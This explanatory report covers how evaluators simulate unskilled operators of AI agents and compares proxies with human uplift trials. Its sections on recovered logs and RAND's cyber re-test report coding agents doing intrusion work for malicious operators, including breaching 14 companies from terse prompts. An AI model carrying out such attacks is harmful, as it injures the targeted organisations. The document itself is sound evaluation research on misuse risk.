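# Simulating naive operators of AI agents with vague instructions, altered prompts and language-model personas

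## What a simulated naive operator is and why evaluators use one

A simulated naive operator is a stand-in for an unskilled person who directs an AI agent. The agent is a language model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a payment service. The operator gives it a goal and answers its questions along the way. In a typical benchmark, the operator is a specialist who knows the task and has described it carefully. The people who use the agent after its release often know much less, and evaluators (developers, government institutes and academic researchers) want to know what happens when these people direct it. Recruiting them is slow and expensive, so evaluators simulate them.

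Suppose a hairdresser who knows no accounting has a folder of photographed receipts and asks an agent to "sort out my receipts". The request leaves open what the receipts are for, which year matters, and what to do with a supermarket receipt that mixes shampoo for the salon with food for the family. A bookkeeper would have settled these questions in the first message and would notice if the agent entered a receipt twice, but the hairdresser may not know that any of this matters.

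### Novices, expert elicitation and uplift

Developers use expert elicitation, which means testing a model with skilled prompting and good tools, to find the most it can do. For the receipts, they would write the bookkeeper's version of the request, connect the agent to a spreadsheet program and let it try again after a mistake. The score measures the agent at its best and is little guide to the results the hairdresser will get.

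A novice, or naive operator, is an operator without skill in the field of the task. Such a person may still be familiar with AI tools, as a hairdresser who talks to a chatbot every day would be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore distinguishes novices from experts separately from "AI-naive" and "AI-literate" users. The difference affects results. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run human trials of language models. One expected that a person who had never used such a tool would benefit little from it, but that the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

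Studies also define "novice" differently. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, admitted people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave them all four hours of training in using language models, so participants were new to laboratory work but not to these tools. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of planning for weapons misuse, required participants in most of its fields to have completed at least one college course but no degree. A success rate from one of these groups does not apply to the other, and a proxy that imitates one group may not resemble the other.

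Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Organisations use the word loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses the term for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison.

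### Three kinds of proxy

A proxy is anything that takes the place of human novices in a test. The simplest is a scripted instruction, a fixed or templated request that the evaluator writes to sound unskilled, such as "hi, can you sort out my receipts? i'm no good at this stuff". Every agent receives the same words, and the evaluator can repeat the test a thousand times, paying only for computing. But if the agent asks which tax year the hairdresser means, the script has either no answer or a stock one ("whatever you think is best"), and the agent has to guess or stop.

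To make an altered prompt, an evaluator starts with a well-written task and removes or rewords parts of it. Suppose a benchmark task is to enter 48 receipts from one tax year in a spreadsheet, with date, supplier, amount and category, leaving out private purchases. A program then checks the spreadsheet. The evaluator might delete the tax year and the rule about private purchases, which makes the prompt underspecified, meaning that it lacks information the agent needs to do the task as intended. Or the evaluator might keep every fact and reword the text, replacing "deductible business expenses" with "things I bought for work". Since the checking program stays the same, any change in the score beyond chance comes from the change in the prompt. But the evaluator chose the deletions, and real operators may not leave out the same facts.

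A simulated user is a second language model that writes the operator's side of the conversation. It works from a persona, which is a description of the person it plays, such as a self-employed hairdresser who has never kept books, needs figures for a tax return and is short of time. The evaluator usually adds some facts for it to give when the agent asks, such as which purchases were private. The simulated user then writes the opening request, reads the agent's replies, answers questions and may end the conversation early. It is the only one of the three proxies that can misunderstand a question partway through the conversation, but it can also draw on a good deal of accounting knowledge that the hairdresser would lack.

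Simulated users are common outside safety work. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), which studies language models that play the customers of shopping assistants, the stated reason for using them is the time and effort that human participants require. A language model also plays the customer in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared these simulated customers with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

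### What human trials cost

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of its kind, which gives an idea of the resources such trials need. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. All had internet access, and about half, chosen at random, could also use language models, which were blocked for the rest. An institutional review board approved the protocol, an advisory board assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. They attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours.

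All this effort produced a fairly imprecise answer. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later added an analysis pooling all the tasks, which estimated that participants with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but it remains unclear whether there was any effect.

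The models were also becoming outdated. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, then got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. By 18 February 2026, the date on the paper, Anthropic had already reported on Claude Opus 4.5, which appears in a table of uplift studies in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). Researchers cannot simply repeat a trial when a new model appears. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that reviewers ask why a study did not try model X or Y, as though it were a benchmark, when every new model requires a new group of participants. Another had seen a model change under the same name while the team was preparing its study.

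Recruitment and grading add to the cost. To get 527 usable participants, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and vetted every registrant by hand. Experts then rated each written plan four to six times. When the task is harmful, participants can only write plans because they can't be allowed to carry them out, so even an expensive trial measures only a proxy for the real outcome.

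One way to save money is to recruit fewer human participants. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a trial, run for the release of Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous biological task, ten of them with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans. Nine of the ten plans written with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten written with Kimi K3, so both medians were zero. The means were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one participant in the Kimi K3 group scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's mean falls to about 1.1.

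Reflection AI acknowledges that the study is "not statistically significant" but still concludes from it that neither model offers novices material uplift. The design cannot support that conclusion because no group worked without AI, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift. The sample was also small. When one person out of ten scores above zero, the usual exact 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, developers should make clear what a small study has the power to show. This study could have detected only a very large difference between the two models.

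The two trials also differed in how they handled people who gave up. Reflection AI excluded a further participant who did not finish, whereas Hong and colleagues' main analysis included the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions and counted them as not having completed the tasks. The second approach is better for studying how novices fail, because giving up is one way they fail.

Trials of this size are not unusual (RAND's early study of attack planning had 15 teams). A simulated operator is appealing by comparison because an evaluator can run it the day a model is released, and again for the next model, without having to recruit or protect human participants.

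### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that an uplift study have at least three conditions: people doing the task with search engines and other ordinary tools, the AI system doing it alone, and people doing it with the AI system. They write H, AI and HAI for performance in these conditions, respectively, and define an uplift ratio U = HAI / H and a synergy ratio S = HAI / max(H, AI). U is above 1 when people do better with the system than without it, and S is above 1 when the pair does better than either the person or the system alone.

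Some invented figures show why the AI-alone condition cannot replace the one in which the human and the AI work together. Out of 100 receipts, the hairdresser files 40 correctly with a search engine. The agent files 90 when it works alone from a bookkeeper's instructions. The hairdresser and the agent together file 60, because the hairdresser never mentioned the tax year and accepted the first result. U is therefore 60/40 = 1.5, and S is 60/90, or about 0.67. An evaluator who substituted the agent's solo score for the missing human trial would report an uplift of 90/40 = 2.25. The solo score can also be too low, because only the hairdresser knows which supermarket purchases were for the salon, and an agent that asks and gets an answer may beat one that works alone.

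Experiments with real people have found a gap between what a model can do and what novices achieve with it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of participants with language models never uploaded an image for analysis, and those who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers checked this. The researchers suggest that benchmarks with expert-written questions overstate what untrained people can get from a model, but they also allow that novices with more practice would have done better. The trial does not separate these two explanations. Its participants also did the work by hand on a chatbot's advice. When an agent carries out the steps itself, the operator has fewer chances to make mistakes and perhaps fewer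 chances to notice the agent's mistakes.

The name "AI alone" is slightly misleading, because somebody wrote the instructions. That person was usually a specialist, so the score partly reflects their knowledge of the task. A proxy test also runs without a human participant, but it replaces the specialist's instructions with ones more like the hairdresser's, in the hope that the result will be close to HAI.

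### Proxy bias and the questions a proxy may answer

How near it lands is the proxy bias, defined as the success rate with the proxy minus the success rate with real novices:

proxy bias = p(proxy) − p(novices)

If an agent completes 70% of receipt jobs for a scripted instruction and 55% for recruited novices, the script's bias is +15 percentage points. A proxy with a positive bias overstates the agent's success at doing what the operator wants, and one with a negative bias understates it. In a test of a harmful task, a positive bias therefore exaggerates the danger and a negative bias hides some of it, which Vaccaro and colleagues would consider the worse mistake. The bias is specific to the agent, tasks and group of novices tested, and to the time of the test, because people get better at using these tools.

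How much bias an evaluator can tolerate depends on the question. To learn how often novices succeed with an agent, the evaluator needs a bias close to zero, or a good estimate of it to subtract. To learn which of two agents serves novices better, it is enough that the bias is the same for both, because it then cancels out. It may not be the same. In this invented case the proxy puts the wrong agent first:

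| | Success with the proxy | Success with novices | Proxy bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 55% | +15 points |
| Agent B | 65% | 60% | +5 points |

For instance, Agent A might guess the tax year instead of asking. If the test uses a script that cannot answer questions, guessing would score better, even though a real hairdresser could have told the agent the year.

Average success rates are of little help in judging whether any novice at all could succeed. Gupta and colleagues distinguish an existence proof, a single demonstration that a model can be dangerous, from systematic uplift across a population of non-experts. In the Beam trial, the participant who scored 56 points makes the two models harder to compare, but that score is the most informative in the data about what a novice can achieve. Small trials easily miss such people. If one novice in a hundred could succeed, a group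 of ten would include none of them about 90% of the time.

Evaluators can run a proxy far more than ten times, and one success with a plain request that an unskilled person might well have typed is good evidence that such a person could succeed. Repeated failure is much weaker evidence that they could not, because a thousand runs of the same script sample the agent's behaviour a thousand times but the operator's only once.

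## What real novices do when they direct AI systems

An evaluator has to know how novices behave to judge whether a proxy resembles one. Six things novices do can change the outcome of a task: they misstate the goal or leave part of it out, believe wrong things about what the agent can do, fail to notice its errors, recover poorly from an error, accept bad output, and give up. Researchers have observed all six in some form, but the evidence is mostly remarks and anecdotes, so an evaluator who wants a proxy to show these behaviours at realistic rates usually has to guess the rates.

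### The people observed

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people in the United States use two commercial agents that could control a web browser, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each participant spent up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks drawn at random from three: planning a three-day holiday with flights and accommodation, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud during a video call and answered an interviewer's questions afterwards.

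None of the participants had used an agent before, but 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily, and 25 had at least a bachelor's degree. They were not novices in the subject either, because the researchers chose familiar tasks so that any trouble would come from using the agent. The study therefore measured inexperience with agents among people who mostly knew chatbots well.

Participants generally completed both tasks and liked the agents. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the average ranged from 69 for making slides with Operator to 91 for making them with Manus. Shome and colleagues nevertheless identified five usability barriers:

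- The agents' abilities did not match what users expected.
- The agents asked for trust, for instance in the form of account passwords, before users had any reason to give it.
- They did not adapt to how closely each user wanted to be involved.
- They required too much explanation from users and produced too much text for them to read.
- They did not recognise their own limits.

All five barriers arise as the user and the agent interact. A proxy that changes only the opening request can partly reproduce the first and fourth, but it cannot reproduce a user being overwhelmed by a page of progress messages.

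The biology study by Zhang defined novices by their inexperience in biology. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, though some had experience of evaluating language models or writing prompts. Ten, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering, could program, and did longer coding tasks. Participants in the AI condition could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the rest had only the internet. The longest task allowed 13 hours, but four of the eight sets of tasks allowed an hour and a half per question.

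Logs recovered from criminals show how operators work when no researcher is present. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes how the security researchers OALABS analyzed more than 1,000 sessions that an attacker ran in 2026 with the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. The attacker had copied the agents onto someone else's server, and the owner found them and downloaded everything, including the prompts. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompt logs from several operators, whose skill ranged from very low to high.

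### Goals left unsaid

A participant in Shome and colleagues' study described how a request ends up incomplete: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Others knew what they wanted but struggled to put it into words. Their choice of flight depended on frequent-flyer miles, the number of stops and the time of day, and these criteria affected one another, so many preferred to pick the flight themselves.

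Another participant asked for slides about bats and received a series of photographs with very little text. The slides were useless because the participant knew little about bats and could not have given a talk from pictures alone. The request had not mentioned this lack of knowledge. An evaluator who deletes facts from a benchmark prompt would be unlikely to produce the same omission, because the original prompt would not have contained that fact.

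Not all participants were vague. Some wrote very detailed opening requests because they thought the first message had to be perfect. Others sent only the first step of the task and planned to send the next one later, but the agent treated the first step as the whole job. A proxy that always writes one short, casual sentence would resemble only some of these people.

The attacker in the OALABS sessions preferred short directives such as "recon this" and let Claude work out the rest. According to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, the prompts were also full of typing and grammatical errors. One of the operators in the Cisco Talos collection, who ran a bulk-email platform, sometimes gave only the instruction "u do it". Both operators knew what result they wanted but left out the method. A capable agent can often supply a missing method from its own knowledge,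 but it cannot determine which tax year the hairdresser has in mind, or which supermarket receipts were for the salon, unless the files contain that information. The OALABS sessions are therefore good evidence that agents can cope with an operator who does not know how to do a task, but not that they can cope with one who has not said what the task is.

Neither Shome and colleagues nor the accounts of the recovered logs report how often goals were misstated or incomplete (OALABS says only that vague prompts occurred "in many cases"). Zhang's participants had little chance to misstate anything, because an expert had already written the question and they could paste it into the chat window.

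### Wrong beliefs about the agent

Participants in the usability study both overestimated and underestimated the agents. One expected Operator to make slides itself, but it needed an outside program such as Google Slides. When Operator asked participants to take control of its browser and sign in, some thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves. One complained, "You're throwing the job back at me." A participant who used Manus, however, had expected to supply all the source material for the talk and was surprised when the agent did the research.

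These beliefs affected what people typed and when. Some participants hesitated to send a request because they feared it would start a long, unnecessary task. Shome and colleagues call this hesitation "prompt gambling". Manus accepts new instructions while it is working, but some participants missed the message about this, and others feared that a new instruction would make it lose its progress. One wondered whether the agent would run faster if it stopped displaying its log.

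Participants revised their beliefs by trial and error during the session, but what they learned applied only to that task. Someone who starts by giving the AI one step at a time may give it the whole job twenty minutes later. A simulated user would have to change in the same way, which a scripted instruction cannot do.

Shome and colleagues did not count how many participants held each belief. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of AI-assisted participants never uploaded an image. Some of them may have seen no need to, so that figure is at most an upper limit on how many didn't know they could.

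### Noticing errors and recovering from them

Fourteen of the 31 participants (45%) ran into at least one operational error, such as Operator freezing when it tried to connect to a slide-making website. Shome and colleagues report no other error frequency. They write that many users did not notice these errors, but do not say how many. Operator usually displayed no error message. Participants who saw that nothing was happening blamed the website, their computer's security settings, or themselves.

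Many participants then reworded the request repeatedly, assuming the agent had not understood it. Rewording does not help when a website is blocking the agent, and the interviewer eventually had to step in. Because of this help, the finding that participants generally completed their tasks overstates what they would have achieved alone. An evaluator who used that finding as the human benchmark for a proxy would be comparing the proxy with novices who had expert help.

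When an agent produced a poor first version, several participants thought it quicker to start again than to ask for corrections. One found that removing a block of text from a slide seemed to take longer than creating the other seven slides. Starting again is sensible when an agent edits badly, so a proxy that always asks politely for a correction would be unrealistic with such an agent.

The bulk-email operator in the Cisco Talos logs was better at noticing errors. Cisco Talos rates the operator as intermediate to advanced with email systems but novice to intermediate as a programmer. The operator regularly spotted implausible statistics, including a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, and pressed the agent to find the cause. But the operator showed little interest in reading the code, and a fault in message authentication lasted throughout the recorded period. This is one case,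 but it fits the idea that people catch errors in the part of a task they know. The hairdresser might quickly notice a receipt for hair dye in the wrong category but miss that the agent has applied last year's tax rules.

Repair instructions could be as short as "figure out what is exactly wrong", and a large share of the sessions consisted of the agent fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. An unskilled user can recover from an error with such brief instructions if the agent can inspect the system and find the fault, but OpenAI's Operator often could not do so in the slide-making sessions. OpenAI has since folded Operator into another product, and agents have changed a great deal since 2025, so the figure of 14 in 31 should not be applied to current agents.

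### Accepting bad output

Zhang's participants were overconfident. Among those who reported 100% confidence, people with language models scored about 45% on average, and people without them scored about 35%. The models thus made people's confidence somewhat more accurate, but even with them, people who were certain were wrong more than half the time, and an operator who is certain of an answer has no reason to check it.

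An analysis of participants' notes found that 83.1% of those with language models tried to verify a model's output and 80.5% asked a model for a direct answer. A language model coded the notes and counted a behaviour if it appeared at least once, so a person who checked one answer counts the same as a person who checked them all. The percentages fit a total of 77, but only 57 people took part in the whole study, so some participants were probably counted more than once.

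In one case Claude and Gemini gave contradictory answers, and the participant searched elsewhere to find out which was right. The participant knew no virology, but the disagreement was a warning that an operator with a single agent would not have had.

Participants in the usability study also rejected output when they could see what was wrong with it. One found that Manus had recommended courses that did not exist, and another doubted an offer to rent a car for $10 a day. Almost none of those who made slides with Manus were ready to present them without changes, mainly because of crowded text and poor images. However, Shome and colleagues report that users were impressed overall, even when they could not complete the task. Satisfaction ratings from real or simulated users are therefore a poor substitute for checking the result.

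Neither study reports how often participants accepted wrong output. Measuring this would require recording every faulty result they saw and what they did next.

### Giving up

The usability study could not show how soon people give up, because participants had a fixed time for each task, were paid $25 for the session, and got help from the interviewer when they were stuck. Some wanted to take back part of the work, such as choosing flights or editing slides. A count of abandoned tasks would miss this partial form of giving up.

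In Zhang's study, a task ended when time ran out or when the participant decided they had made no substantive progress since the last 30-minute checkpoint. Stopping for lack of progress is a form of giving up, but the paper does not report how often it happened. Participants were also paid by the hour ($28 for the written questions and $50 for the coding tasks), which gave them a reason to continue that an ordinary user lacks. One participant described dealing with difficult moments by "either relying on the model or just moving on".

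The closest figure for how often novices quit comes from Hong and colleagues' trial, where 25 participants (16%) dropped out. But that number includes people who had no AI, and leaving a laboratory study after several weeks is very different from closing a browser tab after ten minutes. The 16% is therefore a poor basis for setting how often a simulated user quits.

### Why models alone often did better than novices with models

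Novices had an estimated accuracy of about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with language models, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang describes the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares p/(1 − p) in the two groups, where p is the probability of a correct answer. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, both groups received the scientific paper they most needed, and their scores were similar.

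The models often did better still when they worked alone, but not on every set of tasks:

| Set of tasks | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |

The synergy ratio S is about 0.51 for the first set and 0.70 for the second. Zhang attributes the gap to participants using the models badly and, in particular, relying on them too little. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But part of the gap may come from the comparison itself. On most sets of tasks, the highest score belonged to the best single model, which researchers can identify from the results. The novices had to choose among several models without knowing which was best, and no model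 received more than about a third of their messages.

In a test without a human, the operator is in effect someone who passes on the expert's question word for word and never interferes. As an estimate of what novices achieve, the result is far too high on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with a proxy bias of about +24 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam it is too low, with a bias of about −7 points even for the best model, so no single correction would work for both tests.

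A simulated novice that copies out the question and believes the answer would get roughly the solo score, so on many of these tasks it would do better than the people it is supposed to represent. To match them, it would have to doubt some correct answers as well as accept some wrong ones.

This gap is not a reliable protection against misuse, because a novice could close much of it on such tests by learning to paste in the question and trust the reply, without learning any biology. But a person with their own project has no expert-written question to paste. Zhang's participants did not have to state the goal, which proved difficult in the usability study. With vague goals of their own, they might have fallen further behind the models.

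### Who ends up in the recovered logs

The OALABS attacker broke into at least 14 companies, and the researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical work that the attacker seemed to lack. The attacker also asked Claude to edit a résumé containing their full name, education and location, which supports the description of them as inexperienced.

But this attacker was an unusual novice, who persisted for many sessions and by the end was far more practised with agents than any of Shome and colleagues' participants. The logs came to light only because the attacker had already broken into the server where they were stored. Someone with the same skill who tried for an afternoon and stopped would have left nothing for OALABS to find. The sessions therefore show that someone with little technical knowledge can succeed, but not what share of such people would, because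 nobody knows how many tried.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four-fifths of them had used Claude Code, so most were directing an agent. Each account received a risk score based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The person's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. In the second half of the period, more people with low or medium skill used the model in live operations and not only to prepare for them.

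Cisco Talos concluded nearly the opposite from its logs, finding that an operator's skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. The unskilled operators in those logs produced tools that technically worked but did little, and they found the tools hard to improve. Both findings can be true because they concern different outcomes. Cisco Talos judged the quality of what people built, whereas Guru and colleagues state that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

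Selection may also weaken the correlation in the Anthropic data. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify the person's activities. If unskilled people enter such a sample mainly when they have done a great deal, the difference between skilled and unskilled people will be smaller in the sample than among everyone who tried. An evaluator who modelled a novice on these accounts would leave out the people who gave up, and would probably overstate how far a typical novice gets.

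### Field knowledge, familiarity with AI and persistence

The people in these studies differ in at least three ways that affect how an agent performs for them. Skill can vary even within one person, as it did for the bulk-email operator, who was skilled in one part of the job and close to a novice in another.

| Operators | Knowledge of the field | Familiarity with AI | Time and persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
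| Shome and colleagues' participants | Enough for everyday tasks | Most used chatbots daily, none had used agents | 20 minutes per task, with help |
| Zhang's participants | Little biology | Mixed, some experienced with prompts | Up to 13 hours, with hourly pay |
| OALABS attacker | Low | Extensive use of agents | Many sessions, by choice |
| Bulk-email operator | Good in email, limited in programming | Used an agent as the main developer | Repeated rounds of repair |

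These differences affect different behaviours. Someone who knows the field is more likely to give the right details and to notice a wrong result. Someone who knows the tools is more likely to understand what the agent can do and why it has stopped. A persistent person can make up for a poor first request by trying again. The same agent may therefore get different test results with a patient simulated user who knows no accounting than with an impatient one who does, even if the evaluator calls both "the novice".

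None of the four rows describes the hairdresser, who talks to a chatbot every day but knows no accounting. An evaluator simulating the hairdresser would have to take the gaps in knowledge from one study and the beliefs about agents from another, and would still have to guess when the hairdresser gives up.

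## One plain instruction in place of a novice

A scripted instruction avoids that guess, because the person it represents types one message and does little or nothing afterward. But someone still has to choose the goal, keep the agent running and decide when the work is finished. The evaluator does these things instead, and usually knows the task well, so the test can rely on a good deal of skill even when the instruction sounds unskilled.

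### Writing the instruction

The evaluator starts by choosing a goal that an unskilled person might have and whose result is easy to check. For the hairdresser, it could be a spreadsheet that lists every business purchase of the tax year exactly once. A bookkeeper might ask for it like this:

> Extract the date, supplier, gross amount and category from the receipts dated 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026, exclude private purchases, apportion mixed receipts and save the result as a CSV file.

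The evaluator then takes out the technical vocabulary:

> Please put my receipts from 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026 in a spreadsheet. Leave out the family shopping, and if a receipt has both kinds of thing on it, only count the part for the salon.

No technical term remains, but the agent still gets most of the bookkeeper's decisions, including the dates of the tax year and the treatment of mixed receipts. A hairdresser who thought of all this would hardly need a bookkeeper. To imitate one who has not, the evaluator also has to remove the facts that such a person would not know to mention:

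> Please put my receipts in a spreadsheet for my taxes.

A language model can remove such facts, but the evaluator still has to decide which ones. One way is to ask how the hairdresser would have learned each fact in the script.

Choosing the goal may also take skill, even when the instruction states it in plain words. In mid-to-late 2025, the security companies Wiz and Irregular tested agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text called a flag. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* reports that the agents solved all but one. According to CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets*, they worked quickly and cheaply when a person gave them a clear target, but did much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities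 themselves. An evaluator who names the target has therefore done part of the job, perhaps a part that an unskilled person could not do.

The evaluator then uses the same wording in every run, but another hairdresser might have typed "do my taxes" or asked for a total. Testing several scripts, preferably written by people who lack the relevant skill, would show how much the result depends on the phrasing. Adding spelling mistakes or an apology for being bad with computers changes only the style, and an agent may handle those easily but still be unable to identify which tax year the hairdresser means.

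### What the evaluator does after the first message

A long task seldom runs from start to finish without any attention. The agent may freeze, stop halfway, or report that it has finished when it has not. The evaluator needs rules for these situations, and rules that seem neutral can require knowledge that the hairdresser lacks:

| What happens | Usual rule | What the evaluator must know | A rule that needs no such knowledge |
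|---|---|---|---|
| The agent freezes while reading a photograph | Restart the stuck process | That it is stuck and not just slow, and what to restart | Restart the whole task after 20 minutes without output, once at most |
| The agent stops after 30 of 48 receipts | Type "continue" | That 18 receipts are missing | Type "continue" once whenever the agent stops, whether or not it has finished |
| The agent reports that the spreadsheet is ready | Accept it if the task is done | What a correct spreadsheet looks like | Accept the first spreadsheet that the agent presents as finished |

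An evaluator who types "continue" only when receipts are missing tells the agent that its work is incomplete, even though the word includes no accounting advice. The hairdresser, who has not counted the receipts, might have thanked the agent and closed the window.

Suppose that out of 100 runs with the same opening message, 50 produce a correct spreadsheet without help, 20 freeze and 30 stop too early. An evaluator notices all 50 failed runs and steps in, and the agent then completes 80% of them, or 40, for a success rate of 90%. The hairdresser restarts half of the frozen runs and notices a third of the incomplete ones. The agent completes 80% of these 20 runs, or 16, for a success rate of 66%. The script's proxy bias is therefore +24 percentage points, all because the evaluator steps in on more failed runs and not because of how the request is worded.

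Follow-up rules that need no knowledge to apply reduce this problem, but they may make the evaluator less helpful than a real novice, who might ask why a spreadsheet has only 30 rows. It is therefore worth counting the interventions and reporting the success rate with and without them. The rate without help shows how often the agent succeeds after one plain message. If the two rates are close, the follow-up rules matter little.

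Capture-the-flag challenges largely remove the third difficulty in the table. A player who submits the right flag has solved the challenge, so neither a novice nor an evaluator has to judge the quality of the work. Most everyday tasks, including the receipts, have no comparable check.

### RAND's trial with people

RAND used the same hacking challenges in two studies, first with human participants and later with an agent given plain prompts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the first study, a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, some novices and some with technical skills. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked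 without AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that together made up a complete attack on a practice system.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI access among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. But the estimated effects of AI on chain completion were generally not statistically significant, so the trial gives only weak evidence that AI helped either group finish, or that it helped novices more.

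A gain as large as 18 points can fairly easily arise by chance when groups are small. With 40 novices in each group (an invented number) and completion rates of 20% and 38%, the usual 95% interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to about 37 points. On the harder chains, when nearly everyone in both groups fails, a trial cannot show whether AI brought people closer to finishing unless it also measures partial progress.

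The novices' uplift was greatest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and it suggests that the AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than simply improving their work at every stage. A scripted instruction can't reproduce this effect because a script has no motivation to lose. If AI helps novices partly by keeping them from giving up on the first question, a test without novices will miss that benefit.

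Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference is statistically significant. These comparisons leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their long times would count only in the AI group, and the figures would understate the gain in speed.

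### The same challenges with a plain prompt

In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Their prompts were simple and contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge. A person provided minimal oversight to work around processes that had hung. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, whereas the human participants had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours. Model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20.

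Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no cybersecurity expertise can now solve these challenges in less than an hour, "if the users can install Claude Code". They acknowledge that some non-technical people may still find installing and running it daunting, but expect this obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because chatbots can help with installation.

The result is strong evidence about what the agent can do with little guidance, and the low cost means other researchers could easily repeat the test. It has weaknesses as an estimate of novices' success. The oversight for hung processes is the first rule in the table above, and some novices lack the skill to recognise a hung process. "Solved" also differs from a success rate, because an agent that solves a challenge in one run out of three has still solved it. In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had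 already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about how later attackers might build on earlier break-ins, but it also means that the runs were not all independent. An evaluator who wants a success rate has to restore the practice system to its original state before each run.

### Model, interface and operator

Between RAND's two studies, three things changed at once. The models were newer, an agent that could carry out commands replaced the chatbot, and researchers typed the prompts instead of recruited participants. With two possibilities for each, there are eight combinations, of which RAND observed two:

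| Model and interface | Recruited novice | Researcher with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model, chatbot | Observed in the trial | Not observed |
| 2025 model, agent | Not observed | Not observed |
| 2026 model, chatbot | Not observed | Not observed |
| 2026 model, agent | **Not observed: isolates the operator** | Observed in the re-test |

The combination in bold differs from the re-test only in the operator. Write p(model, interface, operator) for the success rate in each cell. The change between the two studies is then the sum of two parts:

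p(2026, agent, researcher) − p(2025, chatbot, novice)
= [p(2026, agent, researcher) − p(2026, agent, novice)]
\+ [p(2026, agent, novice) − p(2025, chatbot, novice)]

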